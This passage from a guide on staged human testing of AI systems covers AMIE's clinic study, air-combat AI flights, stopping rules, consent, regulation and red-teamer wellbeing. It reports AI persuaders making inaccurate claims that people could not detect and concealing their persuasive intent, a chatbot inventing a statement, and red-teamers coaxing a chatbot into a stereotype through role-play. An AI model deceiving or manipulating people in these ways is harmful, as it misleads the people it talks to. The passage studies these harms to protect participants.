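Patient actors came next. They played 159 scenarios by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, although the doctors were not used to consulting by text. The specialists found no significant difference on the other two measures, which were whether AMIE made things up and whether it recommended urgent care when appropriate. Both matter a great deal for safety, so the case for moving on to patients was that AMIE was about as good as doctors in these respects and better in others.

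AMIE moved on to real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report that the developers first used doctors' feedback and more simulated patients to adapt AMIE to a newer model and to its new job. The study, which an ethics board approved, admitted adults whose clinic records gave English as their primary language and whom clinic staff had judged not to need emergency care. It excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. AMIE talked to patients up to five days before an appointment they had already booked, so every patient was due to see a doctor anyway.

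After a pilot with ten patients, recruitment paused for a planned safety review. Hospital staff read all the data, including the transcripts, to check whether the supervision was working. They changed nothing, and the study continued until 100 patients had completed a conversation. A doctor watched each conversation live and was to stop it if someone was in danger, if AMIE upset the patient badly, if its advice might cause harm, or if the patient asked.

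No supervisor had to stop a conversation. Supervisors added something in three cases, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The study has since appeared in *The Lancet*, and TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that version's count as one invented statement and five clinical clarifications.

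Real patients revealed problems that the actors had not. Fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy, which was worse than in the simulated consultations. About 7% of those enrolled couldn't finish because of trouble with their devices. In 16 of the 60 surveys that the patients' own doctors returned, the doctor reported not having had a chance to read AMIE's report before the appointment. A few sessions with a mock-up that gave no medical advice might have uncovered some of these problems earlier and at little risk.

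AMIE's lead over doctors also disappeared. Reviewers who did not know the source of the diagnoses and plans rated them as similar overall, but preferred the doctors' plans for practicality and cost. However, this comparison was different because the doctors had met the patients, could examine them and read their records, and were meant to receive AMIE's report.

Researchers have used actors again to test AMIE's new abilities. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* tested its treatment of illness over several visits in 100 acted scenarios, with 21 doctors for comparison. Meanwhile, AMIE's original ability, diagnostic conversation, is being studied in real-world care. The clinic study had no control group, so Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, acknowledge that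 it can't show how much AMIE improves on ordinary care. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a larger trial to measure this, subject to ethics approval. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that trial as under way.

### Air combat: a simulator, then a real aircraft

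In the US Air Combat Evolution programme, a person faced the AI before anyone was in physical danger from it. The programme, run by the military research agency DARPA, uses dogfighting, or close-range combat between aircraft, as its test problem. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), the programme began with a feasibility study called the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight companies entered AI agents in knockout tournaments. An agent therefore had to beat other programs before it met a human pilot in 2020, in simulated fights that the pilot could lose without being hurt.

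Developers then loaded an agent onto the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that flies with safety pilots aboard. The agent controlled the real aircraft on several flights, but its opponents and weapons were still simulated. A mistake could now endanger the people on board, but there was no second aircraft to hit and no live missile.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses a test flight in which a neural network helps one aircraft follow another. The plan requires engineers to try every scenario in simulation before the flight. Human pilots fly the aircraft into and out of the test area, and the test takes place in clear weather between fixed altitudes. A buffer leaves a safety pilot in either aircraft enough space to recover if the test crosses a safety boundary. If anything happens outside the expected conditions, the pilots take control and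 end the test.

With such an aircraft available, later teams could move quickly. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a team from the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that formed in 2022 and had its own type of neural network flying live within six months. The paper also lists what VISTA doesn't test, including real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents. A long series of safe flights would therefore provide little evidence of how an agent behaves when a human opponent in another aircraft tries to trick it. The simulated fights addressed that more directly, but without real aircraft.

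*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a separate project that used the same aircraft to test a safeguard. The safeguard is software that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within safe limits. The software passed all 14 planned tests in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft can fly under full AI control, but the researchers had a human pilot fly it for these tests. This order is sensible because a safeguard should be tested against a person trying to defeat it before anyone depends on it to restrain an AI.

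### Gates between stages

A gate is a point between two stages where the programme pauses until someone has checked a set of conditions. A stopping rule, by contrast, can halt a stage partway through. The tester should write down the gate's conditions before the earlier stage begins, because after months of work almost any result can look good enough.

AMIE's safety pause is the clearest gate in the three programmes. The researchers planned it in advance, recruitment stopped completely, and the people who reviewed the data worked for the hospital, although Google's parent company had paid for the study. The reviewers checked the supervision as well as the AI. This matters because the next stage will rely on both. A system can pass ten sessions without the safety operator having to intervene, but rehearsals with deliberately bad sessions can show whether she would notice a problem in time.

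Koster and colleagues used the comparison with 384 people in Democratic AI to choose the network settings that gave the best predictions. To turn it into a gate, they would have had to set a maximum error and collect more human data if the simulator exceeded it. In their game, a poor simulator would have led to a lost vote and some wasted sessions. If the same simulator were used to test an AI before it reached real patients, the limit would be essential.

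The conditions also have to define failure broadly enough to include milder harms. AMIE caused no safety stops, but one doctor called its effect on an appointment somewhat harmful. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, the doctor feared that seeing lymphoma, a cancer, on the list of possible diagnoses had made the patient anxious. If the conditions counted only safety stops, a system could pass however often this happened.

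### The rule of three

Gates often require a number of sessions without a serious event. How much such a run proves depends on its length. If a serious event occurs in a fraction *p* of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

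Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is known as the rule of three. With 300 clean sessions the bound is 1%, and with 30 it is about 10%. The same calculation gave the limit of 0.6% for 500 acted conversations with the crisis chatbot. The table gives exact bounds, which are a little lower than 3/*n* for small groups, and shows how likely a short run is to be clean when the true rate is 2%.

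| Clean sessions | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost none |

A pilot with ten patients can expose very common problems and show whether the supervision works in practice, which is what the hospital staff looked for in AMIE's pilot. Ten patients are too few to show that serious events are rare.

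The 100 AMIE conversations without a safety stop give an upper bound of 3% on the rate of such stops, but the developers switched to a faster model after 50 conversations because the original responded too slowly. They expected little loss of quality and may have been right, but each version was tested in only about 50 conversations, which gives a bound of about 6%. No patient in the study was sent on to emergency care, so the results provide almost no evidence of how AMIE would handle someone who needed it.

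The rule also assumes independent sessions. Suppose that 300 sessions come from 30 people who each took part ten times. If one person's sessions tend to turn out alike, with a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the survey formula used earlier for Cannell's simulated agents gives

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 81

independent sessions. The bound is then nearly 4% instead of 1%. Three hundred people who take part once each provide much better evidence.

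Most importantly, simulated sessions without failures put an upper bound on the failure rate only for simulated people, and the rate with real people may be higher. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice only when a patient is too embarrassed to mention a symptom, and does so in 40% of those conversations. If 5% of real patients withhold a symptom this way, the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% of all conversations. If simulated patients always mention every symptom, the rate in simulation is zero, however many conversations the tester runs.

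The count therefore has to restart at zero when real people enter. It should restart again when patients replace actors, because actors have no symptoms of their own to hide. A change in supervision also matters. If a doctor corrects the system's mistakes before they cause harm, a run without harm is evidence about the system and the doctor together. The tester can account for this by counting every necessary correction as an event, provided that the doctor notices every mistake.

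Closely supervised studies are too small to meet some targets. To show that a serious event happens less than once in 100,000 sessions, the tester would need about 300,000 sessions without one. Late stages can be large. Google Research's *SymptomAI* randomly assigned 13,917 consenting people to talk to one of five prototype agents. But each agent had only about 2,800 users, so even if none of them had a serious event, the study could only show that the rate for that agent was below roughly 0.1%.

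### A model schedule

The following example schedule is for an imaginary chatbot that advises adults about minor symptoms. Its developer wants to show that serious events happen in less than 1% of conversations with patients. A serious event is advice that could cause lasting injury if the patient followed it, or any conversation that a clinician has to stop. The numbers would be different for another system.

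| Stage | Who takes part | Conditions for starting | Grounds for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Listening | 30 adults describe minor symptoms to a nurse, without the chatbot | Ethics review, and consent to use the recordings | The intended users or the task change: record new people |
| 2. Simulation | 3,000 conversations with simulated patients built from the recordings | The simulated patients resemble ten people whose recordings the developer held back | A serious event: fix the cause and start a new count with new scenarios |
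| 3. Actors | 100 actors, one conversation each | No serious event in 3,000 simulated conversations | A serious event: return to stage 2 and add the missing behaviour to the simulation |
| 4. Pilot | 10 patients, one at a time, with a clinician watching live, then a pause | No serious event with actors, and the clinician stops 20 out of 20 rehearsed bad conversations in time | A serious event: return to stage 2. A missed or late intervention: repeat the rehearsals |
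| 5. Supervised study | 300 new patients, one conversation each, with a clinician watching live | Independent reviewers read all ten transcripts and find no serious event and no failure of supervision | A serious event: return to stage 2. A new model: return to stage 3 |
| 6. Wider study | 3,000 new patients, with a clinician checking each conversation before the patient receives any advice | No serious event in the 300 conversations | A serious event, or a group of patients with clearly worse results: return to stage 5 or earlier |

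People take part first here because the simulated patients need human examples to imitate, but these early participants talk only to a nurse. The riskier the system, the more its schedule should look like AMIE's, with long stages before any patient is involved. The refund agent's developer could go straight from simulation to testing with a few hundred crowd workers. The crisis chatbot's schedule would stop at stage 3 until clinicians and an ethics board had reason to believe that going further was safe.

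The rule of three also applies to the 20 rehearsals in stage 4. If the clinician stops all 20 bad conversations, the tester can be 95% confident only that the clinician would miss fewer than about one in seven. More rehearsals would be easy to add, since no patient takes part in them.

Requiring no events is strict, because even a chatbot with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the target, would have a 26% chance of a serious event in the 300 conversations and would then have to go back. The developer could instead plan for about 475 conversations and allow one event. This also gives a bound of 1%, and the same chatbot would pass 92% of the time. She has to choose between these rules before the stage begins. Allowing one event is easier to defend when the event is a conversation that the clinician stopped in time than when it is an injury.

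A developer who goes back must also find the cause. A chatbot whose true event rate is 1% per conversation has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 conversations without an event. If the developer keeps making changes that don't help and retesting, the chatbot has a 22% chance of passing within five attempts. She should therefore report every attempt, including the failed ones, to whoever decides whether the chatbot passes the gate.

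## Protecting the people who take part

Actors, pilot patients and crowd workers all use a system that may still have serious faults. Testers should first identify how the system could harm them, then choose safeguards to fit. For example, a helpline number is useful if a chatbot upsets someone, but not if it tells them to mix the wrong chemicals.

### What the system can change

A study can harm participants by changing their beliefs without anyone noticing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and human persuaders held text conversations with a total of 6,923 people. Among participants who initially opposed the policy under discussion, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. Changing one's mind is not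 in itself a harm, but the AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and participants largely could not tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the fundraisers by about 7p. Nobody could lose more than the bonus, so the possible financial harm was very small.

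Participants can also give away their names by signing petitions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) invited participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and facial recognition. In the second of two experiments, talking to an AI made participants 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Signing may matter more to someone than giving away a pound, since it links her name to a political opinion and, in this study, put her on the organisation's mailing list.

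The best-known trial on emotional harm is by MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who talked for longer tended to end up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. Because participants chose how long to talk, loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it, and testers have to plan for both possibilities.

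An uplift study like the one by Hong and colleagues can teach novices skills that someone might misuse. Debriefing can't make participants forget those skills, so researchers have to choose a task that teaches only harmless ones.

Finally, bad advice about equipment, chemicals or symptoms can physically injure participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that, during preparations for a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a version of ChatGPT that could use sound and video often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. That mistake only caused confusion, but equally confident wrong advice about a real switch could hurt someone.

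### What three large trials report

The three online trials had ethics approval and obtained informed consent, but their papers differ in what else they report. The table covers the main text of each paper.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes and donations | Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Fang and colleagues, four weeks of chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for distress | None reported | None reported | None reported |
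| Hidden from participants | Whether their partner was a person or an AI | That the AI was trying to persuade them | Nothing reported |
| Stopping rule | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Debriefing | None reported | Yes | An off-boarding procedure |
| Later follow-up | About 5 to 10 months later | None reported | None reported |
| Data protection | Most transcripts withheld | Names and email addresses not stored | Personal details removed before MIT received the conversations |

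"None reported" may only mean that the paper left out the safeguards, because such details often go into a supplement or the application to the ethics board. But a tester who copies the published method would leave them out too. The missing stopping rules are the most surprising gap, as the three trials involved more than 20,000 people in total. A ten-minute chat about charity may hardly need a stopping rule, but one matters more when people spend four weeks with a chatbot that might make them lonelier.

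### Screening

Screening means asking people about themselves before they join, so that the tester can turn some away or watch others more closely. Fang and colleagues admitted adults fluent in English. They also measured participants' loneliness at the start and asked about their past use of chatbots. Participants who had already used companion chatbots ended the study more dependent on ChatGPT. A tester could use such answers to decide whose conversations a clinician should read.

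Turning people away protects them but changes what the test can show. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's future users are vulnerable, and that it seriously upsets 20% of them and 1% of everyone else (the figures are invented). The overall rate is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%

A trial that screened out every vulnerable person would measure a harm rate of 1% and miss about half of the harm. The developer would then have to either keep vulnerable people from using the finished product, which is difficult with a public chatbot, or gather evidence about them more safely, for example from actors and clinicians.

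Screening questions can also do harm. A question about past suicide attempts may distress someone, and the answer is sensitive information that the tester must protect. It makes sense to ask only what will affect a decision, and to have a list of local services ready for people who reveal that they need help.

### Consent

Participants can only consent to what they understand. Before they agree, they should know what they will be doing and for how long, the worst the system might do to them, who will read their words, and how to leave. In a study that lasts for weeks, the tester should remind them each week that they can still leave, because they could not have known at the start how they would feel later.

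Payment can make it harder for participants to leave a study. Fang and colleagues paid $100 for completing the full study, and they don't report in their methods section what people received if they stopped early. If they received nothing, someone who became distressed in the third week would have had a good reason to keep going. Paying for each session, with at most a small bonus for finishing, avoids this problem, but the tester will probably get fewer completed records.

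Staff are in a similar position. The ten volunteers at Los Alamos were all employees of the laboratory. An employee may worry about refusing her employer, so someone outside her team should do the recruiting, and her manager should never learn who said no.

### When full disclosure would spoil the test

Some tests don't work if participants know everything about them. Someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to get her signature may resist it more than she would in ordinary life. The petition researchers therefore instructed the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

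The tester should first check whether she needs to hide that the participants' partner is an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive, so some persuasion studies could probably be open about the partner. In a low-risk pilot, the tester can tell a random half of the participants and compare their results with those of the other half. If the results are close enough for her purpose, she doesn't need to hide it.

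If she does need it, she can hide the purpose of the test but not its risks. For a persuasion study, the consent form might read:

> You will chat by text for about ten minutes about a political or charitable cause. Your partner may be a person or a computer program and may tell you things that are untrue. We will not explain the full purpose until the end. You can then change any decision you made and ask us to delete your answers.

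This wording leaves out what the tester is measuring and does not explicitly state that the partner will try to persuade the participant. But it warns her that she may hear falsehoods, which is the fact most likely to affect her decision. She also knows she is in a study, unlike the Reddit users in the University of Zurich's experiment.

The US Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human participants, takes a similar approach. Brief, harmless behavioural studies with adults can involve deception without a full ethics review if participants agree in advance to be unaware of the study's purpose or misled about it. In other cases, a review board may approve a consent procedure that omits information only if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done otherwise, and the omission does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers should explain the omission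 afterwards when appropriate.

A pilot can also show whether keeping the secret is fair. The tester can explain everything to the first ten or twenty people afterward and ask whether they would have taken part had they known. If several say no, she has hidden something that mattered to them and should change the form or the test.

### Limits on exposure and live monitoring

Limits protect participants even when nobody is watching. In the donation experiment, participants could lose no more than their £1 bonus, however persuasive the AI was. A tester can also limit the length of a conversation, the number of sessions and the subjects the system may raise. Fang and colleagues set a minimum of five minutes a day but no maximum. Their heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes a day, so a one-hour daily limit would probably have changed very little.

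Live monitoring is for harms that a limit can't prevent. Fang and colleagues monitored daily usage for extreme cases and found none, but a usage count wouldn't reveal a short conversation that badly upset someone. A clinician should be able to read conversations with a risky system as they happen, as the supervising doctors did with AMIE. For a low-risk system, a program that flags certain messages and alerts staff may be enough.

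Studies shouldn't rely only on the system under test to detect distress, because a system that does this poorly will miss the participants who most need help. Fang and colleagues used language models to classify ChatGPT's replies and found signs that, in about 3% to 4% of messages, the voice versions overlooked a user's distress and didn't suggest contacting anyone, though the classifiers may have made mistakes.

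The tester should also prevent the system from changing unannounced. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping to one version of a model so that the results are interpretable. This also helps protect participants, because the ethics board assessed the risks of a particular system and an update may introduce different ones.

### When a laboratory observer should step in

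Observers in a laboratory uplift study have to keep people safe without helping them succeed. At Los Alamos, participants with no laboratory experience had to insert a gene into harmless bacteria so that the bacteria would produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. They completed the safety training needed to enter the laboratory and worked apart from one another, with someone observing them for safety. When they got stuck, an expert offered help, such as with wording another question to ChatGPT, but did not lead them directly to the next step.

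Given up to two attempts, four of the five people with ChatGPT finished the task, as did three of the five with only the internet. The groups differed by one person, so a single timely hint could have created that difference or hidden a larger one. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the control group's success can't serve as a true baseline because they chose to help.

Their main safety advice is to choose a task that cannot become dangerous. It should use no hazardous materials, and no likely mistake should produce them. A task that uses two harmless liquids is unsafe if they form a toxic gas when mixed, even if the instructions never call for mixing them. They also recommend dividing the task into segments that people can attempt separately, so that someone who fails the first can still attempt the second.

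That advice suggests a procedure for observers:

1. Before the study, list the hazards that require immediate action, and step in whenever one occurs, whatever this does to the results.
2. Remove the hazard and say no more than safety requires. "Put that down and step back" protects the participant without teaching her the method.
3. Don't give technical help during a segment. If she is stuck when the time runs out, record a failure and give her a correctly prepared sample for the next segment.
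4. Record every intervention, and decide in advance how to count it. The simplest choice is to treat the segment as failed and then check whether leaving it out would change the conclusion.
5. Give observers the same script for both groups and, where possible, don't tell them which participants have the AI.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest making future tasks harder by limiting the time, leaving out ingredients or mislabelling samples. People who hurry have more accidents, and mislabelling deceives participants about materials they will handle. Mislabelling is acceptable only if participants would be safe whichever label they believed and have agreed that some of the information they receive may be wrong.

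### A stopping rule for the first 20 participants

Suppose that a tester decides to pause a study if two of the first 20 participants show serious distress. If each participant has the same chance *p* of serious distress, and one person's distress doesn't affect another's, the chance of a pause is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰ − 20p(1 − p)¹⁹

The first term that is subtracted is the chance that nobody is distressed, and the second is the chance that exactly one person is. If the true rate is 1%, which the tester regards as acceptable, this gives

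1 − 0.818 − 0.165 = 0.017

so the rule would halt the study wrongly about 1.7% of the time. The table compares it with two alternatives.

| True rate of serious distress | Pause at 2 of the first 20 | Pause at 1 of the first 20 | Pause at 3 of the first 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 18% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 26% | 64% | 58% |
| 10% | 61% | 88% | 95% |
| 15% | 82% | 96% | 99.6% |

A system that seriously distresses one person in ten would go undetected under the original rule 39% of the time. Pausing the study at the first case of serious distress catches more problems but also stops nearly one acceptable study in five. With only 20 people, no rule of this kind can be both sensitive and free of false alarms. Using 60 people works much better on both counts, but it exposes more people to the system.

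Passing therefore shows very little about how often the study distresses people. If one of the 20 was distressed, the true rate could still be as high as about 22%, using the same 95% bound as the rule of three. A pause doesn't prove there is a fault either, because two cases in 20 are compatible with any rate from about 1% to 32%. The tester should use the pause to read the conversations and look for a cause, and someone with no stake in the study's success should decide whether it restarts.

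The tester should set a lower threshold for more serious events. Two cases may be a reasonable threshold for crying or panic, but one case is enough if the system encourages someone to harm themselves.

The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every case. If she notices only half, a true rate of 10% appears to be 5%, and the chance of a pause drops from 61% to 26%. Asking all participants directly how they feel after the session would improve the rule more cheaply than recruiting extra people.

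An online study can enrol 20 people in a few minutes, and a stopping rule can't protect those who have already finished. The tester should therefore start with one person, then add a few at a time, waiting long enough after each batch to learn about delayed reactions. She should stop at the second bad reaction rather than wait for the twentieth participant.

Long studies also need a comparison group. If 5% of people have a period of serious distress in an ordinary month, a four-week study of a harmless chatbot would trigger the rule 26% of the time. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they couldn't separate the effects of using one from the effects of the season or the holidays. With a comparison group, a tester could pause the study when distress was clearly more common among people using the system.

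### Debriefing

In a debriefing, the tester explains what she kept secret, corrects what was false and reverses what she can. False beliefs are the hardest to correct. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the 37 claims in a typical AI conversation were wrong, each participant would leave with nearly four false claims without knowing which they were. A general warning that some statements may have been inaccurate wouldn't help them work out what to stop believing. If the study has a fixed set of topics, the tester can prepare a page of checked facts on each one and specifically correct the most common errors.

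Decisions are easier to reverse if participants are debriefed before they take effect. In the petition study, participants submitted their names to the petition website and learned the study's purpose afterwards. The researchers didn't store the names, which protected participants' privacy but left the researchers without a list for withdrawing the signatures of people who regretted signing. The paper's main text doesn't say whether participants could withdraw their own signatures.

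A safer design would record the decision to sign, debrief the participant, and only then ask whether to send the signature. This would still give the researchers their data, because they only need to measure the first decision. The same order would work for donations.

### Follow-up

A debriefing can't reveal harm that appears later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again to learn how long persuasion lasts, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views a second time. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on those people had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. For safety, a tester would also ask about distress, regret and new habits, and would do so within days, while help could still make a difference.

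Researchers should try hardest to reach the people who leave a study early. In one four-week chatbot trial, 2,539 people enrolled and 981 are in the final results. Many of the other 1,558 may have become bored or missed too many daily tasks. But if only 1% of them left because the chatbot had upset them, that would be about 16 people, and the published averages would not include any of them. It would take almost no effort to ask people, in one optional question as they leave, whether anything about the chatbot had bothered them.

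### Data protection

Conversations contain more personal information than survey answers, because people mention names, illnesses and quarrels without being asked. The best protection is to collect less of it, for example by reminding participants at the start of each session not to identify themselves or anyone else.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, OpenAI's researchers removed identifying details from the text and sound recordings before passing them to MIT. This kept the details from MIT, but OpenAI's staff or software had to process them first. A consent form should therefore name every organisation that will have the original conversations and give a date for their deletion. It should also say how long participants have to withdraw their data, since the tester can't find a participant's record once nothing links it to them.

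Protecting data can conflict with openness. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't share the persuasion transcripts with outsiders because they often contain personal data, and because someone could use transcripts labeled with their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and the measurements needed to reproduce their results, so other researchers can check the statistics. But they can't read the rest of the conversations to look for harms the original team missed.

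### Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, governs the testing of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. As adopted, it covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and influencing how people vote. The main conditions are:

- The developer must submit a test plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
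- The test may last no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The developer can extend it by up to six more after notifying the authority and explaining why.
- Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data.
- It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
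- People who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability must have appropriate protection.
- Qualified people must oversee the test. After a serious incident, the developer must report it and reduce the danger at once, or else suspend or end the test.

Article 61 requires that participants be told the test's purpose, conditions, duration and possible inconvenience before they consent. They must also be told of their right to refuse or leave, how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded, and the test's official identification number and contact details. Their consent must be dated and documented, and they must receive a copy.

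These rules fit a hiring tool much better than a persuasive chatbot. An employer can ignore a machine's rejection and read the application again, but nobody can as reliably undo a chatbot's effect on someone's opinion. Secrecy is also harder to justify under the Act than under the Common Rule. The Act defines informed consent as agreeing to take part after learning everything relevant to that decision, and Article 60 exempts only some law-enforcement tests from the consent requirement.

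Many of the tests in earlier sections fall outside Article 60. The Act defines real-world testing as testing outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, so a test with crowd workers in a pretend shop doesn't count. An ordinary refund agent is not on the high-risk list, and the Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply to these tests.

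*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that amendments to the Act postpone the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Articles 60 and 61 are in a separate chapter with a start date of 2 August 2026. The postponement doesn't appear to affect that chapter, so a developer should assume that its testing rules already apply and confirm this with the national authority.

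### The US Common Rule and private laboratories

The Common Rule applies to research with human participants conducted or supported by a US federal department or agency that has adopted the rule. A review board must approve the research before it starts, unless an exemption applies. The board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. It checks that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that there are suitable arrangements for consent, privacy and monitoring.

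The rule generally doesn't cover a private AI developer that tests its own system with its own money. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that research without federal funding may not require formal review. Even a federally funded test might not count as research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that only wants to know whether its latest version annoys customers could argue that its test doesn't meet this definition.

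A private laboratory can still come under review in several ways. It may accept a federal grant or work with a university that requires approval for all its studies. The Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for clinical studies of medical products, whoever pays for them. Some states go further. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to all research with human participants. A company can also choose review, as OpenAI did when it and MIT obtained approval from an outside board.

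Protection therefore depends more on who pays for a test and where it takes place than on what might happen to the participants. A student with a federal grant may need a review board's approval for an experiment that a company with millions of users could run without any.

### Should company evaluations have ethics review?

The first argument for extending review is that a developer who wants to release a model has reasons to see its risks as small and its test as urgent, and participants are in a poor position to judge either. Before anyone is exposed, an independent reviewer can ask why the study has no stopping rule, or why it pays only those who finish. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that review would help establish the legitimacy of research on how people use AI.

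Nothing else reliably fills this role currently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes AI evaluation as having virtually no established standards of best practice. Four of its five principles concern whether a study's conclusions are valid and the fifth concerns transparency, so a trial could satisfy all five and still treat its participants badly.

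The main objection is delay. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that large human studies can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models appear from week to week. If every version needed a new study, evaluation could stall. Ethics review would add to the wait, and delaying a test can also cause harm if the developer releases the model without it.

Tests with simulated people need no ethics review, so a slow or expensive review process would encourage developers to leave real people out. They would then rely on simulations that can make a system look better than it is, and customers who had never agreed to a test would be the first to discover its faults.

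A board can avoid much of the delay by approving a protocol instead of a model. Suppose a developer releases a version every 60 days and each review takes 30 (both figures are invented). Separate reviews would take up half of every cycle. One review could instead approve a year of tests with the same kind of participants, the same limits and the same stopping rule, and the developer would report each new version to the board. A new review would be necessary only if the risks changed, for example because the chatbot had gained a voice or the researchers wanted to admit teenagers. A deadline like the AI Act's 30-day limit could also make the wait predictable, although treating silence as approval would be a poor safeguard for the riskiest tests.

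Confidentiality is another obstacle, since a company may not want outsiders to see an unreleased model or a dangerous protocol. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep study plans in access-controlled repositories and arrange independent reviews of the methods before data collection starts. The same reviewers could check how participants are protected, as long as some of them had experience with research on people. An institute that runs its own studies, as the UK's does, would need someone else to review them.

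Tests that could do more harm should also get more review. A test in which a hundred actors ask for imaginary refunds needs little more than a standard consent form and a quick check by one reviewer. A month of personal conversations with a chatbot, or any test with patients, justifies review by a full board, even if that takes several weeks.

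## Protecting the people who watch, and keeping them effective

Ethics review is meant to protect participants. The people who watch a test or score its results are usually staff or contractors, so their protection depends mainly on their employer. A distracted safety operator may also let the system hurt somebody, whereas a distracted participant is behaving much as a real user might. The tester therefore has to consider both how the test could harm its observers and how they might fail at their task.

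### What reading harmful output does to people

Red-teamers try to make a system produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the fault. They are participants because they interact with the system, but they also have to read and judge its output, as an observer would. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on how this work affects them.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are commonly stereotyped as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that stereotype, for example by telling it to play a sarcastic job interviewer. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. They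 filled in questionnaires just before and after the task.

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, an effect of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of people ended the session more distressed than they began. The fall in group esteem is much less certain, because its p-value was 0.049 and, with six scales tested, chance could easily produce one result that close to the usual 0.05 cutoff.

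Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. With so few people, the true share could be from about 9% to 49%. The researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an unscreened group might react worse. But nobody did a different task for comparison, and some of the distress may have come from 45 minutes of hard work. People who found the task more frustrating had larger increases in negative emotions.

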